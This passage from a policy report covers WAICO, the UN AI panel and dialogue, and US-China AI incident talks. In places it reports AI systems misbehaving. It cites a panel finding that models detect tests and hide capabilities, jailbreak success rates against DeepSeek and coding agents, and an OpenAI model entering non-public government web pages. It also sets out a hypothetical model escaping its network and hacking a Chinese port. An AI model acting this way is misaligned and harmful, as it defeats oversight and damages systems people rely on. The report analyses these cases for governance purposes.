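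| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November, the Chinese foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members.

SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the first 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. This overstates their share of the population, which is about 40%, or roughly 3.3 billion people. More than two-fifths of those people live in China.

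The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and every member of the European Union were missing from the August list. Ludovika, the website of a Hungarian university, attributes the American absence to the US government's hostility to regulating AI, and the European absence to the EU's AI Act, which it describes as unlikely to be compatible with WAICO. The first explanation is incomplete, since WAICO's members have not agreed to regulate anything. The US government had already rejected global governance of AI in principle, and it was very unlikely to join an organization that China had designed and would host.

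The absence of some developing countries is more surprising. Seven of the eleven BRICS members signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not. Nor did the BRICS partners Nigeria, Thailand, Bolivia and Uganda. These governments could stay out without publicly rejecting WAICO, and some may simply be waiting. The two Gulf states have ordered large quantities of American chips and may not want to annoy the United States. For India, joining would mean accepting a Chinese-led organization as the main voice of developing countries on AI, a role India had claimed at its own summit in February.

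### What members agree to

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviews the agreement article by article. Article 2 sets out four aims: to make human-centered AI available to all, to create an open and non-discriminatory environment for developing it, to narrow the divide between countries with AI and those without, and to address AI's risks together. Article 3 confines WAICO to civilian AI, so its members will not use it to discuss autonomous weapons or AI in military command.

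According to the same article, WAICO will run a platform that matches countries needing AI products or skills with members that can supply them. It will also help with capacity-building, support joint research and open-source development, and work with other international organizations. It will help members bring their AI strategies, rules and technical standards closer together, and will promote global governance in line with the UN's process. WAICO is not a UN agency, though its members commit to following the UN Charter.

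The organization has two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council, made up of all the members, takes decisions and elects a chair, taking fair geographical distribution into account. The Secretariat carries out the decisions. The Council can also set up further bodies and working groups and admit observers. SESEC describes observer status as open to other states and intergovernmental organizations, and does not mention companies or campaign groups.

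The Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of the members are present. If all efforts to reach consensus fail, a proposal passes with two-thirds of those present and voting. China would have one vote, like every other member, and could be outvoted. With 38 members, a meeting would need 26 of them, and if all 26 voted, 18 could pass a proposal.

Each WAICO member's annual contribution depends on its class in the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency with ten contribution classes and another for the least developed countries. The Council may adjust the contribution for the member's income. It may also accept money from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, provided the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. WAICO can also earn revenue from its projects. These rules would allow China, or a Chinese technology company, to pay far more than China's assessed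 share.

Any state may join with the Council's approval, and there are no conditions about democracy, human rights or domestic AI law. A member can leave by giving at least a year's notice.

#### Ratification

The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it, a threshold that Magliveras thinks could cause trouble. If only three ratify, two will make a quorum, and he warns that a single vote in favor could then be enough for a decision. That would happen only if the second country abstained, because a decision needs two-thirds of the votes. But he is still right to worry about the threshold, because an organization of three would have little claim to speak for the world.

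Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted on 6 November 2026 to ratify the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first to ratify and would keep working to get the organization running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South (Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026)). After China's ratification, the agreement still needed two more.

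### What WAICO provides on frontier risks

WAICO's members have promised to address AI's risks collectively and to promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" systems, but the agreement goes little further. The functions in Article 3 do not include testing models, investigating incidents or warning other governments about them, and none is specific to the most capable systems. China had proposed risk testing, threat-sharing and emergency response in its action plan a year earlier.

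The Council could still create a working group on frontier AI, since it may set up whatever bodies it considers necessary, but the group would struggle to find models to test. China is the only member with companies near the frontier, and the group could not test American models unless their developers chose to cooperate. Most other members also have few specialists who could examine a model independently. A WAICO testing group would therefore depend heavily on Chinese laboratories to assess Chinese models, at least in its first years.

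Magliveras writes that WAICO might one day adopt binding principles without a new treaty, and that the UN would then have to take account of them. But Article 3 describes something much looser, with verbs such as "align" and "promote". WAICO also accepts any state and prefers consensus, so it is unlikely to start with strict limits on its most powerful member's industry.

### What China offers

The attraction for most signatories is practical. China has offered 5,000 training places. Split equally among the 37 other founding members, that would be about 135 places each, which is few for Indonesia but could make a real difference to a ministry in Lesotho or Dominica. China is also offering other countries its AI-based weather warning system, MAZU, according to BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*.

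China's most valuable offer may be its open-weight models, which countries can use without joining WAICO. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish these models, and they are free to download. A government can adapt one to a local language and run it on its own computers, keeping its citizens' data in the country. Nobody in Beijing can switch off that copy, an advantage that became easier to explain after the US government's June order against Anthropic's models.

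Running free models still takes chips, electricity and engineers. American export controls leave China short of advanced chips, so it can give away software more easily than it can build large data centers abroad. The models are also somewhat less capable than the best closed ones, although that may not matter for translating documents or answering citizens' questions.

Safety is a more serious concern. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models for its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers worked for a rival government and DeepSeek has since released newer models, so these figures should not be applied to every Chinese model. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model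 from any country can remove its safeguards, and neither China's offer of open models nor the American plan to promote its own addresses this problem.

#### The proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026, three months after the signing in Shanghai, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They include technologies for models, AI agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The rules would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

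Technology that developers have already released as open source or published in scientific papers would be exempt. Future open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register sales of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

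The proposal fits poorly with China's earlier diplomacy. China is now preparing to decide which of its own AI technologies foreigners may have. In 2023, Xi's Initiative defended every country's equal right to develop AI and opposed technological monopolies, and in Rio, China joined a call for technology and knowledge to be shared worldwide.

The exemptions protect the part of the offer that developing countries already use. A university in Nairobi could keep the Qwen model it downloaded last year. It would be less sure of getting the next one, because officials can delay or refuse even a simplified license. A government that wanted to run a restricted Chinese model in its own data center would probably need Beijing's permission, much as Nvidia's customers need Washington's.

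Safety is also an argument for the controls. A licensing step would let Chinese officials stop a dangerous open-weight model before its release, though they could equally use it to keep China's best technology from competitors.

### Chinese influence or a voice for excluded countries

European critics worry most about the norms that WAICO might spread. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, a collection of comments from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), one contributor argues that the organization exists to normalize Beijing's alternative to rights-based AI governance. The contributor calls Serbia's early membership a "wake-up call" for Europe but concedes that China's bid for leadership is so far more aspiration than impact.

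The agreement gives this criticism some support. It stresses respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", which in Chinese diplomacy usually means that outsiders should not judge how a government treats its own citizens. In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values". Nothing in WAICO's listed aims would prevent a government from using AI for surveillance or censorship.

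China could also gain influence through technical standards, without making a political argument. Suppose a transport ministry sends its engineers to Shanghai for training, builds its systems on a Chinese model and adopts the accompanying test methods. If its staff later write purchasing rules based on the methods they know, American and European suppliers will have to adapt. SESEC sees a resemblance to the Belt and Road Initiative and leaves open whether WAICO will allow real pluralism or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards in practice. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body that links the communications authorities of former Soviet states, lists the harmonization of technical standards first among WAICO's main functions. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence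 Cooperation Organization*, classifies the agreement under design and testing standards.

Another contributor to the CEIAS collection thinks that treating WAICO chiefly as a norm-setting body might be the wrong starting point. Since the signing, the Chinese foreign ministry has indeed emphasized practical cooperation. Joining also does not commit a country to one side's values. Georgia was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in 2024, and Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica three weeks before it signed in Shanghai.

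WAICO's supporters reply that most countries had no real say before. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He argued that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and that "Every nation needs a seat at the table." Xi described the organization as an answer to the call of the Global South.

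The complaint is fair. Kenya is the only African country in the network of safety institutes, and no African government took part in the Bletchley agreement on testing. In WAICO, Kenya, Togo and Lesotho each have the same vote as China. The WAICO agreement gives them no say over the American companies that build most frontier models, and Guterres's point about a handful of countries also applies to WAICO, which China proposed, hosts and may largely finance. In August WAICO was still settling its leadership. The smaller members' influence will depend partly on whom the Council elects to chair it, who runs the Secretariat, and whether a member other than China can get a project funded.

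## 2024 to July 2026: the United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions devoted to AI in 2024. Kenya, Togo and Lesotho had votes equal to China's in the Assembly long before the signing in Shanghai.

The United States led the General Assembly resolution of 21 March 2024. It promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems that would also help sustainable development, according to Mishra (2024), in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. China was among its 123 co-sponsors, as DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) reported. China led the resolution of 1 July, on capacity-building, which the United States co-sponsored. Bloomberg (2024) called China's resolution largely symbolic. In a speech that Geopolitechs published, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said 143 countries supported it.

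The wording of China's resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), helps explain why Washington could support it. Member states reaffirmed the American resolution, called for respect for human rights and intellectual property, and wanted technology transfer to be "on mutually agreed terms". China got a call for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which sounds like a mild objection to American chip controls. Member states also supported a central role for the UN in development cooperation, which is much less than Xi Jinping had wanted in 2023, when he proposed UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. The two governments could easily support each other's texts because neither had to change a policy.

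### The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325

On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. Members decided in the compact to create an independent scientific panel on AI and to begin a global dialogue on AI governance. They also committed to closing the AI divide between and within countries and to developing options for voluntary funding of capacity-building.

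Spain and Costa Rica then led the negotiations on how the panel and the dialogue would work. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that the European Union welcomed the consensus behind the resolution. At the same meeting the United States demanded a recorded vote on an unrelated resolution and cast the only vote against it, but let the AI resolution pass.

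| | Scientific panel | Global dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Governments, companies, academics and civil society |
| Selection | The Secretary-General holds an open call and proposes a list, which the General Assembly appoints | All UN members may attend |
| Output | One report a year summarizing existing research, with shorter briefs if needed | A summary by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country |
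| Limits | Civilian AI only; reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | Civilian AI only; a platform for discussion and sharing good practice |
| Duration | Three-year terms | Up to two days a year, with meetings fixed only for 2026 and 2027 |

Because the panel is "non-prescriptive", it can report to governments that some models behave differently when tested, but cannot tell them to license those models. No country or employer may have more than two members on the panel, so the United States and China together can fill at most four of the 40 seats, although they dominate computing power. UN employees may not serve, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

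The dialogue comes closest to negotiation in its second year. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting have to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI. Those understandings will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact.

### The American vote against the panel

The UN launched the dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, a day after the United States opposed it at the Security Council, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025) records that China's representative at the launch asked for equal participation, decision-making and benefits for all countries.

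More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the panel. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them after a review by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office, according to the Inquirer. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) pointed out that American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as Russia and China.

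In the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer also quotes her refusal to "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and her complaint that the UN had chosen the panel's members in a "nontransparent way".

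The panel is not allowed to make recommendations, so the objection to regulation does not fit it. The complaint about transparency is better founded. The resolution required an open call with published criteria, but it did not require Guterres to explain why he picked one candidate over another. The Assembly also voted on all 40 names together. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to one member, a Russian nominee whom it linked to a large state-owned bank. Britain did not object to the list, but it urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and settling disagreements.

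### The first dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

The UN invited all 193 members to Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries came, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organizations from outside government, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) counted more than 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. Some members stayed away on either count, but far more countries attended than had signed any of the summit declarations.

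There were so many speakers that most had only three minutes before their microphones switched off. The United Nations' transcript of the first morning, *Setting the Scene*, shows the foreign minister of the Republic of the Congo running out of time while explaining how the dialogue could help form a global consensus.

Many speeches followed the pattern of the written submissions, in which governments had put capacity-building first and most other groups had put safety first. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that works with China at the UN, described AI as "first and foremost a development issue". The group wanted permanent support for universities, regulators and research centers instead of isolated training courses, and new voluntary funding to pay for it.

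But several developing countries also asked for more safety work. Cambodia suggested that governments cooperate on monitoring incidents, so that one country's experience could help the others. Eswatini's prime minister thought voluntary principles were not enough and wanted enforceable rules. Zambia spoke for a group of countries interested in capacity-building, and China promised to support the group's work. The group proposed sharing safety-testing data and risk-assessment tools, and urged states not to impose unilateral economic measures.

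#### What the United States, China and the European Union said

The United States attended despite its vote in February. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office that Michael Kratsios directs. Tanner and colleagues describe this as working-level participation. Strickland emphasized AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. According to *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026), an attendee's account, she also wanted governments to treat industry as a full partner because companies often understood AI development better than governments did. Her message was milder than the one Kratsios had given in New Delhi, where he had cited the dialogue itself as an example of excessive fear.

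China sent its minister of industry and information technology. He called the UN the main channel for governing AI and defended every country's equal right to develop it. He also credited the open models DeepSeek and Qwen with making AI cheaper to adopt. He supported ethics reviews and balancing safety with development, and mentioned "unforeseen" risks without naming any. He then invited the delegates to the Shanghai conference later that month.

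The European Union concentrated on evidence. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, said the political debate on AI was "outpacing the empirical one" and that the panel had to work free of outside pressure. According to the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he warned of a race to the bottom in which developers pursued technical advances regardless of the consequences. He also said recent developments in frontier AI had shown that governments needed to share information quickly. This was a practical concern for his audience, since Europe had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model less than four weeks earlier.

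Guterres made the clearest request for common work on frontier models, though he cannot impose any of his proposals. He asked for shared baselines and evaluation methods for these systems. He also proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would not put any AI system accessible to children on the market without child-specific testing and independent oversight.

The ITU's AI for Good summit opened as the dialogue was ending, in the same convention center. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) found a very large Chinese delegation there, while the heads of the leading American AI companies and prominent Trump administration officials were absent. Chinese speakers promoted free models to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere. But a Tanzanian official said "America leads the pack", and Cameroon was testing a system for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. A week of UN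 meetings lets a government reach dozens of potential customers at once, and China made much more use of that opportunity than the United States did.

### The panel's preliminary report

The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members wrote their preliminary report in about six weeks. Ressa told the delegates in Geneva that it was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because it contained only what all 40 members could accept.

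Several findings suggest that governments would struggle to enforce safety rules even if they agreed on some. According to the panel members who presented the report, advanced models can sometimes detect a test and then hide their capabilities. Independent verification has no settled standards, so outsiders depend on whatever access developers choose to give. In one study cited in the presentation, attacks on AI coding agents succeeded up to 84% of the time.

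The panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents could handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while methods for controlling the agents lagged behind. By November, METR was measuring a doubling about every 3.6 months. The panel reports once a year, so it will have trouble keeping its figures current, though it can publish briefs between reports.

The panel considered the concentration of computing power and concluded that giving people access to AI would not by itself close the divide between countries. A country also needs the skills and institutions to influence how AI develops. Ressa's example was Tigrinya, a language spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry with the staff to test such a system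 could catch these errors before they harmed a patient. Capacity-building can therefore improve safety, at least in everyday uses of AI, so the choice between the two in the written submissions is partly a false one. The choice is more real for frontier models, because training civil servants in Lesotho does not make a model built in California safer.

The panel had less to say about which rules work. The member who presented its findings on governance said that researchers could hardly measure how governance really affects a company or a country, and that much of the evidence from developing countries was missing. The panel plans a brief on how well different governance tools work, which may be more useful to ministries than another list of risks.

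#### Doubts about its independence

Two days after the presentation, Tech Policy Press published *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence*, by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues. Tanner and colleagues include the article in their reading list.

Ressa had already told the delegates that the members answered "to no government and no organization, only to the evidence". The resolution's conflict-of-interest rules and its limit of two members per country or employer partly support this claim. But she also acknowledged that people from industry sat on the panel, and outsiders cannot easily check a promise of independence. The procedures that Britain asked for in February would help, because readers could see how the members had handled a disputed finding.

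Critics could cite some of the remarks made at the presentation. The co-chairs had declined to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicize the evidence. Yet Bengio, giving his own opinion, called the current path "seriously dangerous", and another member called for coordinated international standards. The member presenting the governance findings, who was from China, cited China's cooperation with the UN as an example of helping developing countries, according to the UN's automatic transcript. These remarks do not show that a government influenced the report, but they do show how easily experts can slip from describing evidence to giving advice or praising a country's policy.

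### What a forum without enforcement can do

According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of emerging agreement: AI holds promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity; gaps in computing power, skills and money still determine who benefits; governments and companies must protect human rights, especially children's; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the four covers testing frontier models, although most of the groups outside government had put safety first.

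The UN is better placed to help countries build AI capacity. On the second day, officials presented a survey of the UN's AI work that found 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies. Only 87 involved more than one body, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. A ministry looking for help could easily miss most of them, so the UN has listed them in one online directory. Guterres also said that more than 20 countries had nominated training centers for a new network, and that he would soon propose a global fund for AI. The fund would matter more than the directory, but it needs donors.

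A universal forum also gives poorer countries evidence that they could not afford to collect themselves. Tanner and colleagues summarize a July discussion in which some participants saw the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for developing countries to influence AI governance. Others found it too abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model.

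That doubt seems justified for the most dangerous systems. The February vote showed that the United States could not stop the UN from studying AI. But most of the leading developers are American, and neither the panel nor the dialogue can make a company hand over a model or reveal a test result. The UN can help governments agree on what to ask companies for, but it depends on national governments to obtain it.

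The dialogue may not have much time left. The resolution describes it as annual but schedules only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. Guterres, who spent years promoting the idea, leaves office at the end of 2026. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, argued in Geneva that one or two meetings could not be enough. The General Assembly can extend both the dialogue and the panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, during the session that opens in September 2027. A majority could do so over American objections, as it did when it appointed the panel, but it could not require the United States to send anyone more senior than an adviser.

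## 2024 to November 2026: direct talks between the United States and China

The UN cannot make the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, cooperate, but they can talk directly. President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Their officials met once, in May 2024, and then held no formal talks on AI risks for more than two years. In 2026 President Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits in six months.

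### Geneva, May 2024

Officials from the two governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first formal talks on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the two delegations. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, which included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator.

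The delegations reflected different aims. The United States wanted a specialist channel for managing AI's risks and misuse. China seems to have seen the talks partly as a way to steady the overall relationship, as climate talks had done before. Its diplomats responsible for North America were well placed to do that, but they did not usually handle technical negotiations on AI.

The Americans also raised the misuse of AI, including by China, which Geopolitechs takes to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. The Chinese objected strongly to American restrictions on their AI industry, including export controls on chips. China wanted the UN to have the central role in governing AI, which the Americans did not endorse.

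The officials produced no joint statement or project. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and both wanted to continue. The governments agreed to hold a second round, but it never took place under Biden. Trump's officials were lukewarm about safety talks when they took office in 2025, and discussed chip controls and access to computing power with China instead. Chips had been China's main grievance in Geneva and were the part of AI on which the two sides disagreed most.

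### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed that AI should not make that decision.

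The promise was easy for the United States to make because it had adopted the same policy for its own weapons in 2022. The statement is also narrow, since it does not cover AI systems that detect incoming missiles. A false warning from such a system could mislead a president who still made the final decision. Neither government offered the other a way to check that it was keeping the promise.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing has proposed building on the statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia, and by having China and the United States agree on more detailed red lines, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

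### The Beijing summit and the new models' cyber abilities

Chinese experts asked for new talks well before Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume, and in February, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, whose hacking abilities gave the two countries a more concrete risk to discuss. Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC during the Beijing visit that Mythos had been a "step function jump" in ability and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. He wanted a protocol with China to keep such models away from non-state actors like criminals and terrorists. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, also cited Mythos that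 week as evidence that managing AI risks had become a global issue.

Criminals who can break into American banks can probably break into Chinese ones, so both governments have a reason to stop them. But Bessent's aim would require more of China than of the United States, because an agreement would eventually have to deal with the open-weight models that Chinese developers publish.

On 19 May, four days after the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to begin a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet formally announced the agreement. Bessent counted the planned talks among the visit's three most important achievements. Trump was less committed, telling Fox News that it was hard to put up guardrails while the two countries were competing, but also that "we want to have some guardrails".

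Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about 18. In the meantime, the US government imposed and then lifted its controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) links the controls to a hacking incident connected with China, but Anthropic's account describes only a jailbreak, so the link is uncertain. The US government was also considering restrictions on American companies that used Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem and might at best produce agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

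### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, mainly to discuss trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions the AI discussion in one sentence, without details. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents. There is no sign that the teams agreed on Triolo's definition.

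Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit. By then AI safety was a prominent political issue in the United States. The researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and the heads of several companies had called for stricter regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that stricter regulation would require cooperation with China, but insisted that China must not become the dominant AI power. At first, Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

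The leaders nonetheless agreed on a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel. The two governments published separate statements on 25 and 26 September. The statements are nearly identical on AI, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
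| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | The same, for AI incidents |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | The passage uses "AI" throughout |

The disagreement over the name is mostly cosmetic, since the White House uses "super intelligence" for all AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that Xi had accepted the term, but Chinese officials kept saying "AI". The difference between "by" and "in" matters more, because the American wording would have allowed a meeting before November, whereas the Chinese wording requires one during the month. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so they presumably counted the New York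 discussion as the first.

Chinese officials put more emphasis on joint action afterward. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Reuters later reported that Trump had said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

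When a reporter asked on 28 September whether talks between the United States and China would be enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo replied that China wanted the UN to remain the main channel, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

The Washington summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) treats this as a separate agreement from the AI channel. The two could be hard to keep separate in practice, because officials may not know at first whether a hacked power station is a technical accident or a military attack.

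### How an incident channel would work

Some commentators have compared the AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but Washington and Moscow had more than one arrangement. From 1963 a direct line connected the leaders, originally by teleprinter. In 1971 the two governments agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Since 1988 centers in both capitals have exchanged routine notices, such as those for missile tests. Together, these arrangements covered most of what an AI channel would need: a defined trigger, people on duty, a standard message and an understanding of what to do next.

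The two governments have agreed to create a channel between them for AI incidents, but have publicly settled only its outline. Bessent added on 10 November that it would be direct and that either government could use it to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after a warning. Neither government's account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November provided these details.

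An obvious trigger for a warning is a model that escapes its developer's control and damages systems in the other country. Others might include the theft of a dangerous model, or an attack by criminals who have tricked one into helping them. Officials would have to report many minor failures if the threshold were low, and might embarrass their own companies, but if it were too high they might never use the channel, and nobody would know whether it worked. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the countries still lacked shared criteria, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had warned of the same mistake in May.

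A hotline between leaders would suit a crisis, but a warning about a misbehaving program must reach someone qualified to understand it, at any hour. That suggests a permanent duty office with technical staff. Bessent's Treasury has led the talks, but a finance ministry is an unlikely place for such an office. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

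If one government shared information about an AI incident with the other, the recipient would need to know when it began, which systems it affected and how to recognize and stop it. The sender would want to hide how its model works and any software flaw that could also be used against its own networks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could hinder even that. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai insisted on reciprocity, saying China would not accept a passive role in a risk-assessment system defined by the United States alone.

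At a minimum, the recipient could acknowledge the message and protect its systems. The governments might also agree not to retaliate while they investigated, or to help each other stop the program. Neither government has said publicly that it has accepted any such duty.

### A hypothetical incident

The following example is hypothetical, but part of it resembles a real case from June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

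Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills on a closed network. Overnight the model finds a way onto the internet. It mistakes the control software of a container port in Ningbo for part of the exercise, breaks in and leaves a program running there. The cranes stop. In the morning the company's engineers notice the connection and shut down the model, but the program in Ningbo keeps running.

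The company first has to tell its own government, but the channel connects governments and does not by itself require companies to report anything. American officials would then have to decide whether a halted port was serious enough for a warning. Without a written threshold, this might take hours, since some of them would object to admitting fault or revealing what the model could do.

Meanwhile, the port's security staff can see that the attack came from American servers. If the two countries are in a dispute over Taiwan that week, officials in Beijing may well suspect an American intelligence agency.

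A useful warning would give the time of the intrusion, the addresses of the servers and instructions for removing the program, and state that no American agency had ordered the attack. Chinese engineers could check the technical details against the port's records within minutes and restart the cranes, but they would have no way to verify the denial. An intelligence agency could send the same message to cover up a real attack. The Chinese government would be more likely to believe the warning if the United States had already sent accurate ones about smaller incidents. This is a good argument for a low threshold for sending warnings, or at least for regular exercises. Xiao has proposed joint exercises of this kind.

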